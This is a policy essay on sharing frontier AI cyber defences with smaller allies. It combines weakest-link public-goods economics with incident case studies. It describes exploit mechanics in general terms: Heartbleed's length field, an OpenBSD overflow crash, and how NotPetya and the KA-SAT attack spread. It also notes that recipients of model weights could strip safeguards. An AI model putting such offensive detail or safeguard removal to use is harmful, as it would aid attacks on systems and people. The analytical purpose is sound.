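# Sharing frontier AI defences with smaller allies: weakest-link security, burden-sharing and the risk of leaks

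## What would be shared, and who holds it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. During 2025 and 2026 they became very good at finding software flaws that let intruders in. A few companies in the United States and China build these models, and most other states, including close US allies, can use them only as foreign customers. Sharing frontier AI defences means that a state or company with such a model (the donor) uses it to help protect an ally with less money and fewer specialists (the recipient). This help can range from a software update to a copy of the model itself. Donors hesitate because a model that finds flaws for a defender to fix can also find them for an attacker, and because an ally may lose or misuse what it receives.

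### Vulnerability, exploit and patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make it do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists.

Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in April 2014, is a simple example. It had been in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections, for two years. OpenSSL has a "heartbeat" function that keeps a quiet connection open. *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) explains that one computer sends some random data and a number giving its length, and the other computer should send the same data back. The flawed versions never checked the stated length against the amount of data received. The exploit is a message that states a false length.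 An attacker could send one byte, state a length of 16,000, and receive 16,000 bytes back, made up of that byte and whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the secret key with which the site proves its identity.

The patch adds the missing comparison. In NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, the formal description by the US standards agency, the check is

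1 + 2 + payload + 16 ≤ record length

Here "payload" is the stated length of the data, and "record length" is the number of bytes that actually arrived. The 1, 2 and 16 are the sizes in bytes of the message type, the length field and some padding. For the attack above, the left side is 16,019 and the right side is 20, so a patched server discards the message.

That line of code protected nobody until server operators installed it. They also had to replace their certificates, because an attack through Heartbleed left no trace and they had to assume their keys had already been stolen.

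### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

Finding a flaw of this kind means reading code closely enough to notice a missing check. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American developer Anthropic had a model do this. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold an interesting bug, and separate copies then worked down the list. Each copy read its file, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to test the guess. It either found nothing or wrote a bug report with steps to reproduce the fault and a proof-of-concept exploit. A final copy judged whether the reported bug was real and worth attention.

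One flaw found this way had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Its networking code checked that the end of a range of numbers was valid but did not check the start. An attacker could crash the machine remotely by choosing a start value about 2^31 away from the expected one, which made an arithmetic comparison overflow. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

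The difficulty for a donor begins with the proof-of-concept exploit, which convinces a program's maintainers that the flaw is real but also gives an attacker most of what they would want. Anthropic did not set out to build an attack tool. Carlini and colleagues report that the model's ability to exploit flaws came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching them.

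Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. It turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test on Mythos Preview, announced that April, the model succeeded 181 times. A donor who had planned to share a model that could find flaws but not exploit them would have had about two months to do so.

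Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large American developers, calls the cyber capabilities of such models "inherently dual-use" in *The AI Security Landscape*. The paper lists defensive uses besides finding flaws, including sorting security alerts, writing rules that detect new attacks, and rewriting old programs in safer programming languages. These uses help an attacker much less than finding flaws does. They also matter less to sharing, since much routine defensive work does not need a frontier model, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity*. Allies cannot easily get deep code analysis elsewhere, and it is the capability with the most obvious use in attack.

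### Who builds frontier models

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states". They and others estimate that the two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. The figure appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and is based on a count by the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2025, about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

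Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer and somewhat lower estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or roughly 82 per cent together. The earlier figure counts clusters and this one counts chip deliveries, so the gap between them need not mean that the rest of the world is catching up. On either figure, all other states together have between a tenth and a fifth. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

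Model production is concentrated in the same places as computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since a model can qualify through citations or historical interest, so the count overstates the smaller producers' position at the frontier. Companies made more than 90 per cent of the models, so sharing a frontier defence means dealing with a firm as well as a government.

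Other states could in principle build their own, and many are trying. CNAS tracks 185 government-backed projects in "sovereign AI", meaning AI capacity that a state supports for its own strategic purposes. The obstacle is cost. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips, the normal unit for frontier work in 2026, takes three to five billion dollars of capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. CNAS finds that, outside the ten largest spenders, a country's disclosed funding for all its projects rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, perhaps a tenth of the price of one cluster. Research staff are scarce and expensive, and new power supplies take years to arrive. The cost of the final training run has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

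Better methods alone halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability about every eight months, so a determined state can build something like last year's model. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this but argue that such a state still lags behind the systems its adversaries may be using, which is a poor position for a defender.

A producer state and its companies hold a defence that a smaller ally lacks and cannot build in time. The company that owns the model chooses its customers, but the government can overrule it. In June 2026, for example, a US Commerce Department export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for every user worldwide. The question is whether the government and the company should share the defence with the ally, and in what form.

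### Five forms of sharing

A donor can share the benefits of a model without handing over the model itself. The five forms of sharing below are ordered by how much the recipient holds, from least to most.

The donor can share finished patches for common software. It uses its model to find flaws in widely used programs, such as browsers and operating systems, and the makers publish the fixes. The recipient gains protection without needing AI specialists, but it is worse off if it installs the patch late, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018 and 20 hours in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports tests by Anthropic in which Mythos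 Preview did in hours what had taken weeks. Hospitals and water utilities often cannot patch that quickly. In one survey that IAPS cites, only 15 per cent of organisations running industrial control systems applied patches at least monthly.

*Private reports of flaws.* The donor tells the recipient, or the maker of the software the recipient uses, about a flaw before a patch exists. This gives the recipient time to shield its systems, but the recipient could also keep quiet and use the flaw to attack others. Some states have systems that allow this. IAPS describes a Chinese one that channels new vulnerabilities to the state, which either passes them on to developers or keeps them for offensive operations. A more ordinary problem is having too many reports to handle. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws Mythos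 Preview had found. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that Anthropic and around 50 partners then found more than 10,000 critical flaws in a month, faster than anyone could check and fix them.

The donor's specialists could use the model to test the recipient's networks for the recipient. Organisations that can afford it already hire teams to break into their networks and report how they did it. IAPS notes that such tests are too expensive for many defenders and that AI can make them cheaper. The recipient would get a list of confirmed weaknesses in its own systems, including systems that no other country uses, but foreign specialists would know about those weaknesses before the recipient's staff had fixed any of them.

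Under *managed access*, the recipient's own staff use the model through the developer's servers, subject to rules about who may use it and for what. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both work roughly this way. The recipient can use the model on whatever worries it most, but could also misuse it to build exploits. The donor could withdraw the service overnight, and the recipient must be willing to send sensitive code to a company abroad.

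A donor could share a model's weights for the recipient to run on its own machines. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and whoever has them can run it without asking permission. The recipient would gain a defence that no foreign government can switch off. But a thief could steal the weights, or the recipient could strip out the safeguards that discourage attacks, and the donor could not take anything back. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of the machines at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many states could afford even if they could never train a frontier model.

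Some weights are already public. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them, and CNAS finds that most countries with model projects adapt one of these instead of training a frontier model. However, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, performed worse than leading models in a joint British and American government test, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Given 41 recent flaws in a browser component, it never achieved the most severe result, control over what the machine runs. The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, achieved it on about 20. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less out of them than the testers did. Even so, an ally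 that relies on open weights has a weaker tool than its donor has. Giving the ally the weights of a closed frontier model would remove that gap, but it would risk the worst leak a donor could suffer.

Nearly all the evidence on these forms comes from cyber defence. Biological defence is the second case, because a model that helps design a treatment may also help someone make a pathogen, and because states have more experience of sharing a finished product in that field, namely vaccines.

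The choice among the five forms depends on several questions, discussed below in this order: whether a group's security depends on its least protected member; when a breach in one state harms its allies; why a stronger state might pay for a weaker one's defence; what vaccine distribution shows about sharing protection; how allies already help one another in cyber defence, and how much help a recipient can absorb; what current programmes offer; whether the tools favour attack or defence; how the tools leak; and on what terms a donor can withdraw access.

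## How a group's security can depend on its least protected member

A common argument for sharing defences with poorer allies is that a group is only as safe as its weakest member. Economists have worked out when this is true, beginning with the American economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander decides alone how high a dyke to build along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods the whole island once it tops the lowest dyke. An islander who builds a three-metre dyke next to a neighbour's one-metre dyke gets only one metre of protection.

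Other illustrations followed, and Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, lists several of them, including a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship. In each case the protection is a public good, meaning that everyone in the group enjoys it whether or not they paid for it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what the members put in. Hirshleifer treated the sum as one possibility among several. If x1, x2, ..., xn are the efforts of the n members and F is the protection that the group ends up with, the three main rules are:

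- the weakest-link rule, F = min(x1, x2, ..., xn)
- the summation rule, F = x1 + x2 + ... + xn
- the best-shot rule, F = max(x1, x2, ..., xn)

All three rules apply in cyber defence. Finding a flaw in a program that every ally uses comes close to the best-shot rule, because one discovery is enough for everybody. Working through a shared backlog of bug reports follows the summation rule, because an hour of checking is worth about the same whichever ally does it. Patching a network that the allies share is closer to the weakest-link rule, because an intruder may need only one unpatched machine.

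*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives power grids and oil pipelines as further examples, since the failure of a single component can disable the whole system. Its introduction adds that physically unconnected targets can have the same weakness for political reasons. One spectacular terrorist attack may persuade the public that an entire counter-terrorism policy has failed, even if the other targets were defended successfully.

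### Why each member matches the lowest effort

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. In the model, member i chooses an effort x_i and receives

P(F)v_i − c_i x_i

P(F) is the probability that the system works, v_i is the value of a working system to member i, and c_i is member i's cost per unit of effort. More protection always raises P, but by less with each extra unit.

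Suppose that the weakest-link rule holds and every other member makes a very large effort. A member will then raise its own effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, where v_i P′(x_i) = c_i. This preferred level is higher for members with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, v_i/c_i. If another member stops short of that level, the first member will match the lower effort, because spending more would not raise the minimum. Each member's best choice is therefore the smaller of its own preferred level and the lowest effort anyone else makes.

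This produces many Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no member gains by changing only their own choice. If every islander builds nothing, nobody gains by building alone, because the sea would still come in next door. If everyone builds to half a metre, nobody gains by building higher, and anyone who wants at least half a metre loses by building lower. The same is true of every shared height up to the one the least willing member prefers. Above that height, this member would build lower and everyone else would follow.

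Every member does better at the highest of these equilibria, so Varian takes it to be the likely outcome. The member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then sets the level of security for the whole group. Even a careful member can have a low ratio, either because it runs little of value on the shared system (a small v_i) or because it lacks specialists and pays heavily for every improvement (a large c_i). A donor can do little about v_i, but it can lower c_i by sharing a tool that finds flaws cheaply.

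Even the highest equilibrium can be too low for the group. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to a diagram in the original paper, shows why with two members, one of whom prefers more effort than the other. Raising both members' effort from the lower preferred level towards the higher one helps the keener member at the other's expense. If each further unit of effort costs more than the last, the best level for the two together lies between those two levels, and neither can reach it alone.

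### An example with three states

Suppose three states share a system, each values a working system at 10, and P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). With no effort the system is sure to fail, and each unit of effort removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk. A unit costs the first state 1, the second state 2 and the third state 5.

Setting 10e^(−x) equal to a state's unit cost c gives its preferred effort, x = ln(10/c), and the corresponding probability, P = 1 − c/10. The first state prefers an effort of 2.30, which gives a probability of 0.90. The second prefers 1.61, which gives 0.80, and the third only 0.69, which gives 0.50. Under the weakest-link rule, any common effort between 0 and 0.69 is an equilibrium, and the best of these, 0.69, gives P = 0.50.

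The best outcome for the three together is the one that maximises the sum of their payoffs. If all make the same effort x, that sum is 30P(x) − 8x, since a unit of effort from each costs 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. It is largest when 30e^(−x) = 8, which gives x = 1.32 and P = 0.73. This joint optimum depends on the average cost of effort, unlike the equilibrium, which depends only on the highest cost.

| Rule and case | Effort | P | Payoffs of the three states |
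|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, best equilibrium | 0.69 each | 0.50 | 4.3, 3.6, 1.5 |
| Weakest-link, joint optimum | 1.32 each | 0.73 | 6.0, 4.7, 0.7 |
| Weakest-link, third state's cost cut from 5 to 2 | 1.61 each | 0.80 | 6.4, 4.8, 4.8 |
| Weakest-link, first state's cost cut from 1 to 0.5 | 0.69 each | 0.50 | 4.7, 3.6, 1.5 |
| Summation, equilibrium | 2.30 from the first state alone | 0.90 | 6.7, 9.0, 9.0 |

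Cutting the third state's cost to 2 raises the best equilibrium to 0.80 for everyone, and the first state gains about 2.1 and only has to raise its own effort to match. Halving the first state's cost saves it a little money but leaves the group as exposed as before. A producer state that keeps a better defensive tool to itself gets the same result, to the extent that the weakest-link rule describes its situation.

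The third state is worse off at the joint optimum than at the equilibrium, with 0.7 instead of 1.5, because it would be paying 5 a unit for protection that mostly benefits the other two. Such a state would take a loss by meeting a common standard without help, which is one reason richer members may prefer to pay.

Varian considers a legal remedy in which a court sets the level of due care at the joint optimum and makes any member who falls short pay the others for their losses if the system fails. With that penalty, the third state in the example would raise its effort to 1.32. This works for firms that answer to the same court, but sovereign allies mostly do not. A state that expects to end up with 0.7 instead of 1.5 under the penalty also has good reason not to agree to it.

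Under the summation rule, by contrast, the first state makes all the effort because it has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and the other two free ride. P reaches 0.90, short of the joint optimum of 0.97, and helping the third state would achieve nothing unless it cut that state's cost of effort below the first's. In Varian's account, the best-shot rule leads to the same result. The example also has a second best-shot equilibrium, in which the second state makes all the effort and P is 0.80. The first state could raise P to 0.90, but it would gain a benefit of 1 at a cost of 2.30, so it makes no effort.

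Group size also matters. If a fourth state joins, with the same value of 10 and a unit cost of 8, the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule falls from 0.50 to 0.20. If the newcomer's cost is 10 or more, it falls to zero. Under the summation rule nothing changes, because the first state was already making all the effort. Varian shows more generally that, when costs vary between members, a growing group becomes more reliable under the summation rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. If all members have the same values and costs, however, the best weakest-link equilibrium is the joint optimum for a group of any size, so the shortfall in the example comes entirely from the differences between the states.

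### What people do in experiments

Varian assumes that members settle on the best equilibrium available, and the first laboratory test was encouraging. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had subjects contribute to a public good under each of the three rules. Theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, where holding back also lowers one's own protection, and the most under the best-shot rule. When players moved in turn and the later one knew what the earlier one had done, the results strongly confirmed the prediction under all three rules. When players submitted sealed bids at the same time, which is harder, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

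The best-shot part of this result has held up. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair* (2002), Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund ran a similar two-person game with 126 students in all, over 14 rounds. When the larger contribution counted, 61 per cent of games in the last five rounds ended as theory predicts, with the first mover giving nothing and the second paying for everything. The free rider earned $1.14 and the payer $0.35. When the sum counted instead, with the same payoffs, only 17 per cent of games ended that way, and the players gave fairly similar amounts. People seem readier to let one member carry the whole burden when a second contribution would plainly be wasted.

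The weakest-link result depends on group size. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) points out that Harrison and Hirshleifer's games had two players. Groups of three also tend to do well, but in groups of four or more, contributions usually fall quickly to the minimum.

In a four-player game, each player picks a whole number k from 1 to 7 and earns 0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k, where m is the lowest number in the group. If all four pick 7, each earns 1.3. If all four pick 1, each earns 0.7. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns 0.1. Picking 7 makes sense only for a player who is confident that all the others will too, and each additional player makes that confidence harder to sustain.

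In theory, leadership solves this problem. Varian shows that if members choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, the only equilibrium is the best one, because the first mover knows that the others will match its choice. Cartwright and colleagues tested a weaker form of leadership, in which one player chose publicly and the other three then chose at the same time. Some groups did well, with leaders who chose high numbers and followers who responded. Most groups did not, and volunteers led no better than players picked at random. The researchers attributed the failures mostly to leaders, who often chose numbers that were too low.

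Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, tried a different remedy. They put students into groups of five and gave each 60 tokens. A player who contributed c tokens earned 60 − c + 2m, where m was again the lowest contribution. Each player would have earned 120 tokens if everyone had contributed fully, and 60 if no one had contributed. The students played ten games, each in a new group. They contributed about 35 tokens on average in the first game, but contributions then sank towards zero and averaged about 17 over all ten games. The groups earned 43 per cent of what they could have.

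In the second version, contributions produced the same total surplus, but the group had to bargain over how to divide it. A randomly chosen member proposed shares, and the proposal passed if at least three of the five voted for it. Contributions stayed steady at about 38 tokens on average, and efficiency rose to 60 per cent. Members who contributed more received more, about 1.75 tokens on average for each extra token. When the researchers hid individual contributions during the bargaining, effort collapsed much as it had without bargaining.

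All the players in these games had the same costs, so poverty cannot explain why they failed. They failed because they did not trust one another to keep contributing. This weakens the case for sharing tools as a complete remedy. A cheaper tool raises the highest effort at which the group could settle, but does not ensure that it settles there. In the three-state example, a group stuck at an effort of 0.3 would stay there after the third state's cost fell from 5 to 2, unless something also persuaded the members to raise their effort together.

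The bargaining result suggests that a benefit the group can divide afterwards, along with a record of who did what, might persuade them. Protection itself is hard to divide, but the group could divide access to a model or joint funding. The record may be harder to provide, since governments do not usually publish how quickly they patch their systems. A small group of allies may do better than the students did, because its governments deal with each other for decades, whereas the students met strangers in every game.

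### Walls inside the island

Brooks, an economist at the University of Tasmania, objects to the island story itself, because nothing in it prevents an islander from building a dyke around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. That islander would stay dry whatever the neighbour did.

Brooks considers a square island with two owners, A in the west and B in the east. Each owner's coastline is as long as two sides of the square, and the boundary between them is as long as one. If both build only along the sea, they pay for four sides of dyke in total. If A distrusts B and encloses the western half completely, A pays for three sides. B can then use A's inner wall and pay for only two, which makes five in all. Cooperation therefore saves them only the inner wall, which is worth much less than the difference between a dry island and a flooded one. If B cares very little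 about flooding, the two may be better off in total when A encloses only its own half than when they share the cost of a common dyke.

Brooks finds similar problems with most of the other illustrations. Wartime convoys left ships with engine problems behind. The liner *Queen Mary* made most of the Atlantic crossing alone, relying on its speed for protection from submarines. In the First World War an enemy could overrun part of a front without the rest of it collapsing. Brooks accepts that the Maginot Line, which the German army went around through Belgium, seems to fit the rule.

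For allied networks, an inner wall means filtering or refusing an ally's connections, or keeping the most sensitive systems separate. In the three-state example, suppose that walling itself off raises the first state's unit cost by half, from 1 to 1.5, which is the ratio of three sides to two on Brooks's island. The first state would then choose an effort of 1.90, reach a probability of 0.85 and earn about 5.7. That is more than the 4.3 it gets from the best weakest-link equilibrium, so it would rather wall itself off than accept an exposed ally. But it would earn 6.4 if the third state's cost fell to 2, so helping the ally is better than walling itself off if the help costs the first state less than about 0.7. If no wall were possible, help would be worth up to about 2.1.

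The objection cuts the value of sharing in this example by roughly two-thirds, but two things could raise it again. First, a dyke costs only labour and materials, while cutting off an ally also means losing the joint work that led the states to connect their networks. Second, Brooks finds that the weakest-link rule returns once the islanders have built a common dyke, because raising one's own stretch then does nothing unless one also builds an inner wall. Allies that run joint systems have already made the same choice as the islanders, and are more exposed to one another than allies that only exchange information.

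### When effort above the minimum still counts

The second objection is that few real defences follow the weakest-link rule, under which any protection a member has beyond that of the least protected member adds nothing to the group's security. A well-defended network is usually safer than a poorly defended one, even if both have the same poorly defended ally.

Hirshleifer's correction already contains a way of describing such cases, which is to rank the members' contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight and add the results. If every weight is 1, this gives the summation rule. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it gives the weakest-link rule. Weights that fall gradually, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4, give something in between. For efforts of 1, 2 and 4, the weakest-link rule gives 1, summation gives 7 and the intermediate weights give 3.

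Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call the intermediate case the weaker-link rule. An extra unit of effort from the member doing least raises protection the most, but extra units from other members can still add something. The paper's examples include pest control, enforcement of treaties against smuggling, and networked users' precautions against computer viruses. The last is close to allied cyber defence, and probably describes most of it better than the island does.

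The change matters because it allows free riding again. Arce and Sandler analyse two games in which each of two states contributes 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. In the first, each state's benefit is 2 if only one unit is contributed, 4 if each gives one, 6 if one gives two and the other one, and 8 if both give two. This game has seven equilibria. In three, the states contribute equally, as they would under the weakest-link rule. In the other four, one state gives more than the other, either 1 unit to 0 or 2 to 1. The best outcome, in which each state gives two units for a net payoff of 4, is still an equilibrium, but so are these unequal ones.

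The second game has sharper diminishing returns. The first unit brings each state 3 instead of 2, while one unit from each still brings 4 and two units from each still bring 8. The only equilibria in definite choices are now those in which one state gives a single unit and the other gives nothing. The contributor nets 1 and the free rider 3. Each would net 4 if both gave two units, but either could then net 4.5 by dropping to one. Under the weakest-link rule, a recipient that neglects its own defence bears the full loss from doing so. Here it bears only part of the loss, and part of a donor's help may replace effort that the recipient would have made anyway.

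The stronger state can still gain by contributing more. In the second game, it nets 1 if it contributes one unit, because its partner then contributes nothing. If it contributes two units, the partner's best reply is to contribute one, and the stronger state nets 2.5. But it would net 3 if it contributed nothing and its partner supplied a single unit, so each state would rather wait for the other to start. Arce and Sandler suggest that a treaty or an alliance can settle this by signalling in advance what each state is to do, and that states will follow the signal if doing so is better for each than acting alone.

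## When a breach in one state harms its allies

Computer Weekly's *Nato supports collaboration on cyber security* (2019) reports that Antonio Missiroli, then a NATO assistant secretary general, made the weakest-link argument at a Brussels conference, based on the claim that everyone in cyberspace is interconnected. But the weakest-link rule can hold between states only if a failure in one can reach the others. There are five main channels: connected networks, shared suppliers, shared secrets, the use of one state's computers to attack another, and the political obligation to respond to an attack on an ally.

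### Connected networks

On 27 June 2017 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, attacked Ukraine with a destructive program that became known as NotPetya. It got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. According to Lawfare, the hackers redirected computers that were trying to update M.E.Doc to a server they controlled in France.

After that, NotPetya spread without human help. It used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) two months earlier to enter computers that lacked a recent Microsoft patch. It also collected passwords from each infected machine's memory and used them to get into others, including patched ones. It then encrypted the disks and displayed a ransom demand, although the attackers had kept no record of the codes that would undo the damage.

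The NotPetya malware spread to large foreign companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traces the costs for eight listed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Denmark. The drug maker Merck lost about $670 million, the delivery company FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Together the eight firms lost about $1.8 billion, and their customers lost a further $7.3 billion because orders went unfilled. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most, but the paper reports no significant effect on the customers' own customers. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion (CyberScoop, *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*).

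The losses were not only financial. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) describes a hospital group in Pennsylvania that lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week.

NotPetya came close to following the weakest-link rule inside each company's network. The rule was weaker between states, because the infection followed company boundaries. A Danish firm with no office or connected partner in Ukraine was much less exposed to infection than Maersk, however badly Ukrainian firms patched their computers. Separation within a company's network also limited losses. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute to its systems not being fully integrated. Reckitt Benckiser, a consumer goods company with a little over half of WPP's assets, lost $117 million.

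Stopping an outbreak can follow a different rule from preventing one. A few weeks before NotPetya, another self-spreading program hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recounts that it spread until a researcher found a kill switch. That one discovery helped everybody, which fits the best-shot rule.

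AI may push connected networks closer to the weakest-link rule, because attackers can afford to try every member of a group. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March 2026 that one full attempt by an AI model to break into a simulated company network cost about £65. At that price, one attempt against each of NATO's 32 members would cost about £2,000. No public model could complete the simulated attack at the time, but by July the strongest closed models completed the 32-step test used on Kimi K3 six or seven times in ten. Real networks have staff watching them, and the British agency found the models' attacks fairly easy to detect, but a poorly staffed ally is the least likely to notice them.

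### Shared suppliers

Two states can depend on the same supplier even if their networks are not connected. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite broadband service owned by the American company Viasat.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic shortly after three in the morning, UTC, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. The attackers had also entered the network that staff used to manage the service, through a misconfigured remote log-in device. From there they sent ordinary management commands to many household modems at once, which overwrote important data in the modems' memory and left them unable to connect. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service, and Viasat shipped nearly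 30,000 replacement modems.

Some of the modems were in wind turbines. Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reports that the German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote link to 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept running automatically, and the grid operators could still control their output. According to Power Technology, Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability because the operators had other means of communication. Repairs were slow because many wind farms had no backup link and technicians had to replace the hardware. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* dates the recovery to 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack.

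Better defences in Ukraine's ministries would not have prevented this. The attackers got in through the ground network, which a subsidiary of the European satellite operator Eutelsat was still running on Viasat's behalf. Government customers on a part of the service that Viasat managed directly were unaffected.

A breach can also start in the strongest state. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software helps organisations monitor their networks. Customers installed the updates as usual, and the spies stole information from several major US government agencies, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2023). Soon afterwards Chinese hackers broke into servers around the world that ran Microsoft Exchange, another American product. At least 30,000 of the victims were in the United States. A small ally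 could have been running either product, however well it had secured its own networks. If the United States had spent heavily on its least protected ally's networks, that would have prevented neither attack.

When states share a supplier, the best-shot rule, under which the strongest defender sets the level of protection for all, fits better than the weakest-link rule. The same is true of any flaw in shared software. A producer state can therefore do a lot for poorer allies by using its models to help secure the suppliers they share.

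This works less well for suppliers that only one country uses. American agencies and companies have good reason to examine Microsoft's software, but they had little reason to examine a Ukrainian tax program before June 2017. Testing an ally's own systems, or giving its staff access to a model, could add the most for such local software.

### Shared secrets

In the autumn of 2020 the NSA discovered that Chinese military hackers had entered Japan's most sensitive defence networks. According to the Washington Post's investigation, they had deep, persistent access and were looking for plans, capabilities and assessments of military weaknesses. The head of the NSA and a White House official flew to Tokyo to warn the defence minister and the prime minister. The hackers were still inside in early 2021. That autumn the Americans learned that Japan had made little progress, and a second senior delegation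 went to Tokyo in November.

The delay was partly due to a lack of trust. The South China Morning Post's *US warned Japan that China was hacking its defence networks, officials say* reports that Japan wanted proof, which intelligence agencies cannot always give without exposing their sources, and was reluctant to let Americans into its networks. Japan later planned to spend $7 billion on cybersecurity over five years and to quadruple its military cyber force to 4,000 people. Japan is one of the world's richest countries, so lack of money does not explain the weakness, and a cheaper tool would not have persuaded officials who doubted that they had a problem.

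Nobody has published an estimate of what Japan or the United States lost. Japan's defence minister said in 2023 that the ministry had not confirmed any leak of classified information. Officials' accounts include an American threat to share less with Japan, but they don't document any actual cut. Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, had indicated that closer data-sharing could slow down if Japan did not secure its networks. Once the story was public, however, the Pentagon said it was "confident" about sharing intelligence with Japan (The Japan Times, 2023).

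Hughes and Ogi (2026) describe an older case. In 2006 and 2007, it emerged that a junior Japanese naval officer had copied details of the American Aegis missile-defence system onto a disc and passed it to colleagues, who made their own copies. The United States temporarily stopped shipping parts for a radar upgrade to a Japanese destroyer. Japan signed an agreement with the United States on protecting military secrets in 2007 and passed a stricter secrecy law in 2013. Hughes and Ogi think Japan's practices were often better than its critics assumed. They also report that Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, told Japanese politicians in April 2022 that cybersecurity was the "biggest weak point" of the alliance.

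The same worry applies to NATO. Pitcairn pointed out in *A Missed Chance for NATO's Cybersecurity Future* (2013) that members may receive confidential information about American nuclear weapons, even though NATO leaves each member to protect its own national networks.

A shared secret is even more fragile than the weakest-link rule implies. If n states hold it, and state i keeps it safe for a year with probability p_i, then the probability that it stays secret is

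p1 × p2 × ... × pn

provided that breaches in different states are independent. Suppose that three states hold the secret, two with a probability of 0.95 and one with 0.70. The secret survives the year with a probability of 0.63, which is lower than the weakest state's own figure. Making one of the two stronger states perfectly secure raises this only to 0.67, while bringing the weakest state up to 0.95 raises it to 0.86. Shared secrets therefore follow the weaker-link rule of Arce and Sandler.

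The donor can also leave the weakest state out. The secret then survives with a probability of 0.90, slightly better than after successful help, and the donor pays nothing for new defences. But it loses whatever the ally would have done with the information. That loss is large with Japan, because the two militaries plan to operate together, and would be much smaller with an ally that plays no part in joint operations. Stronger states therefore have the best reason to improve the security of the allies they most need to include, who are not necessarily the poorest.

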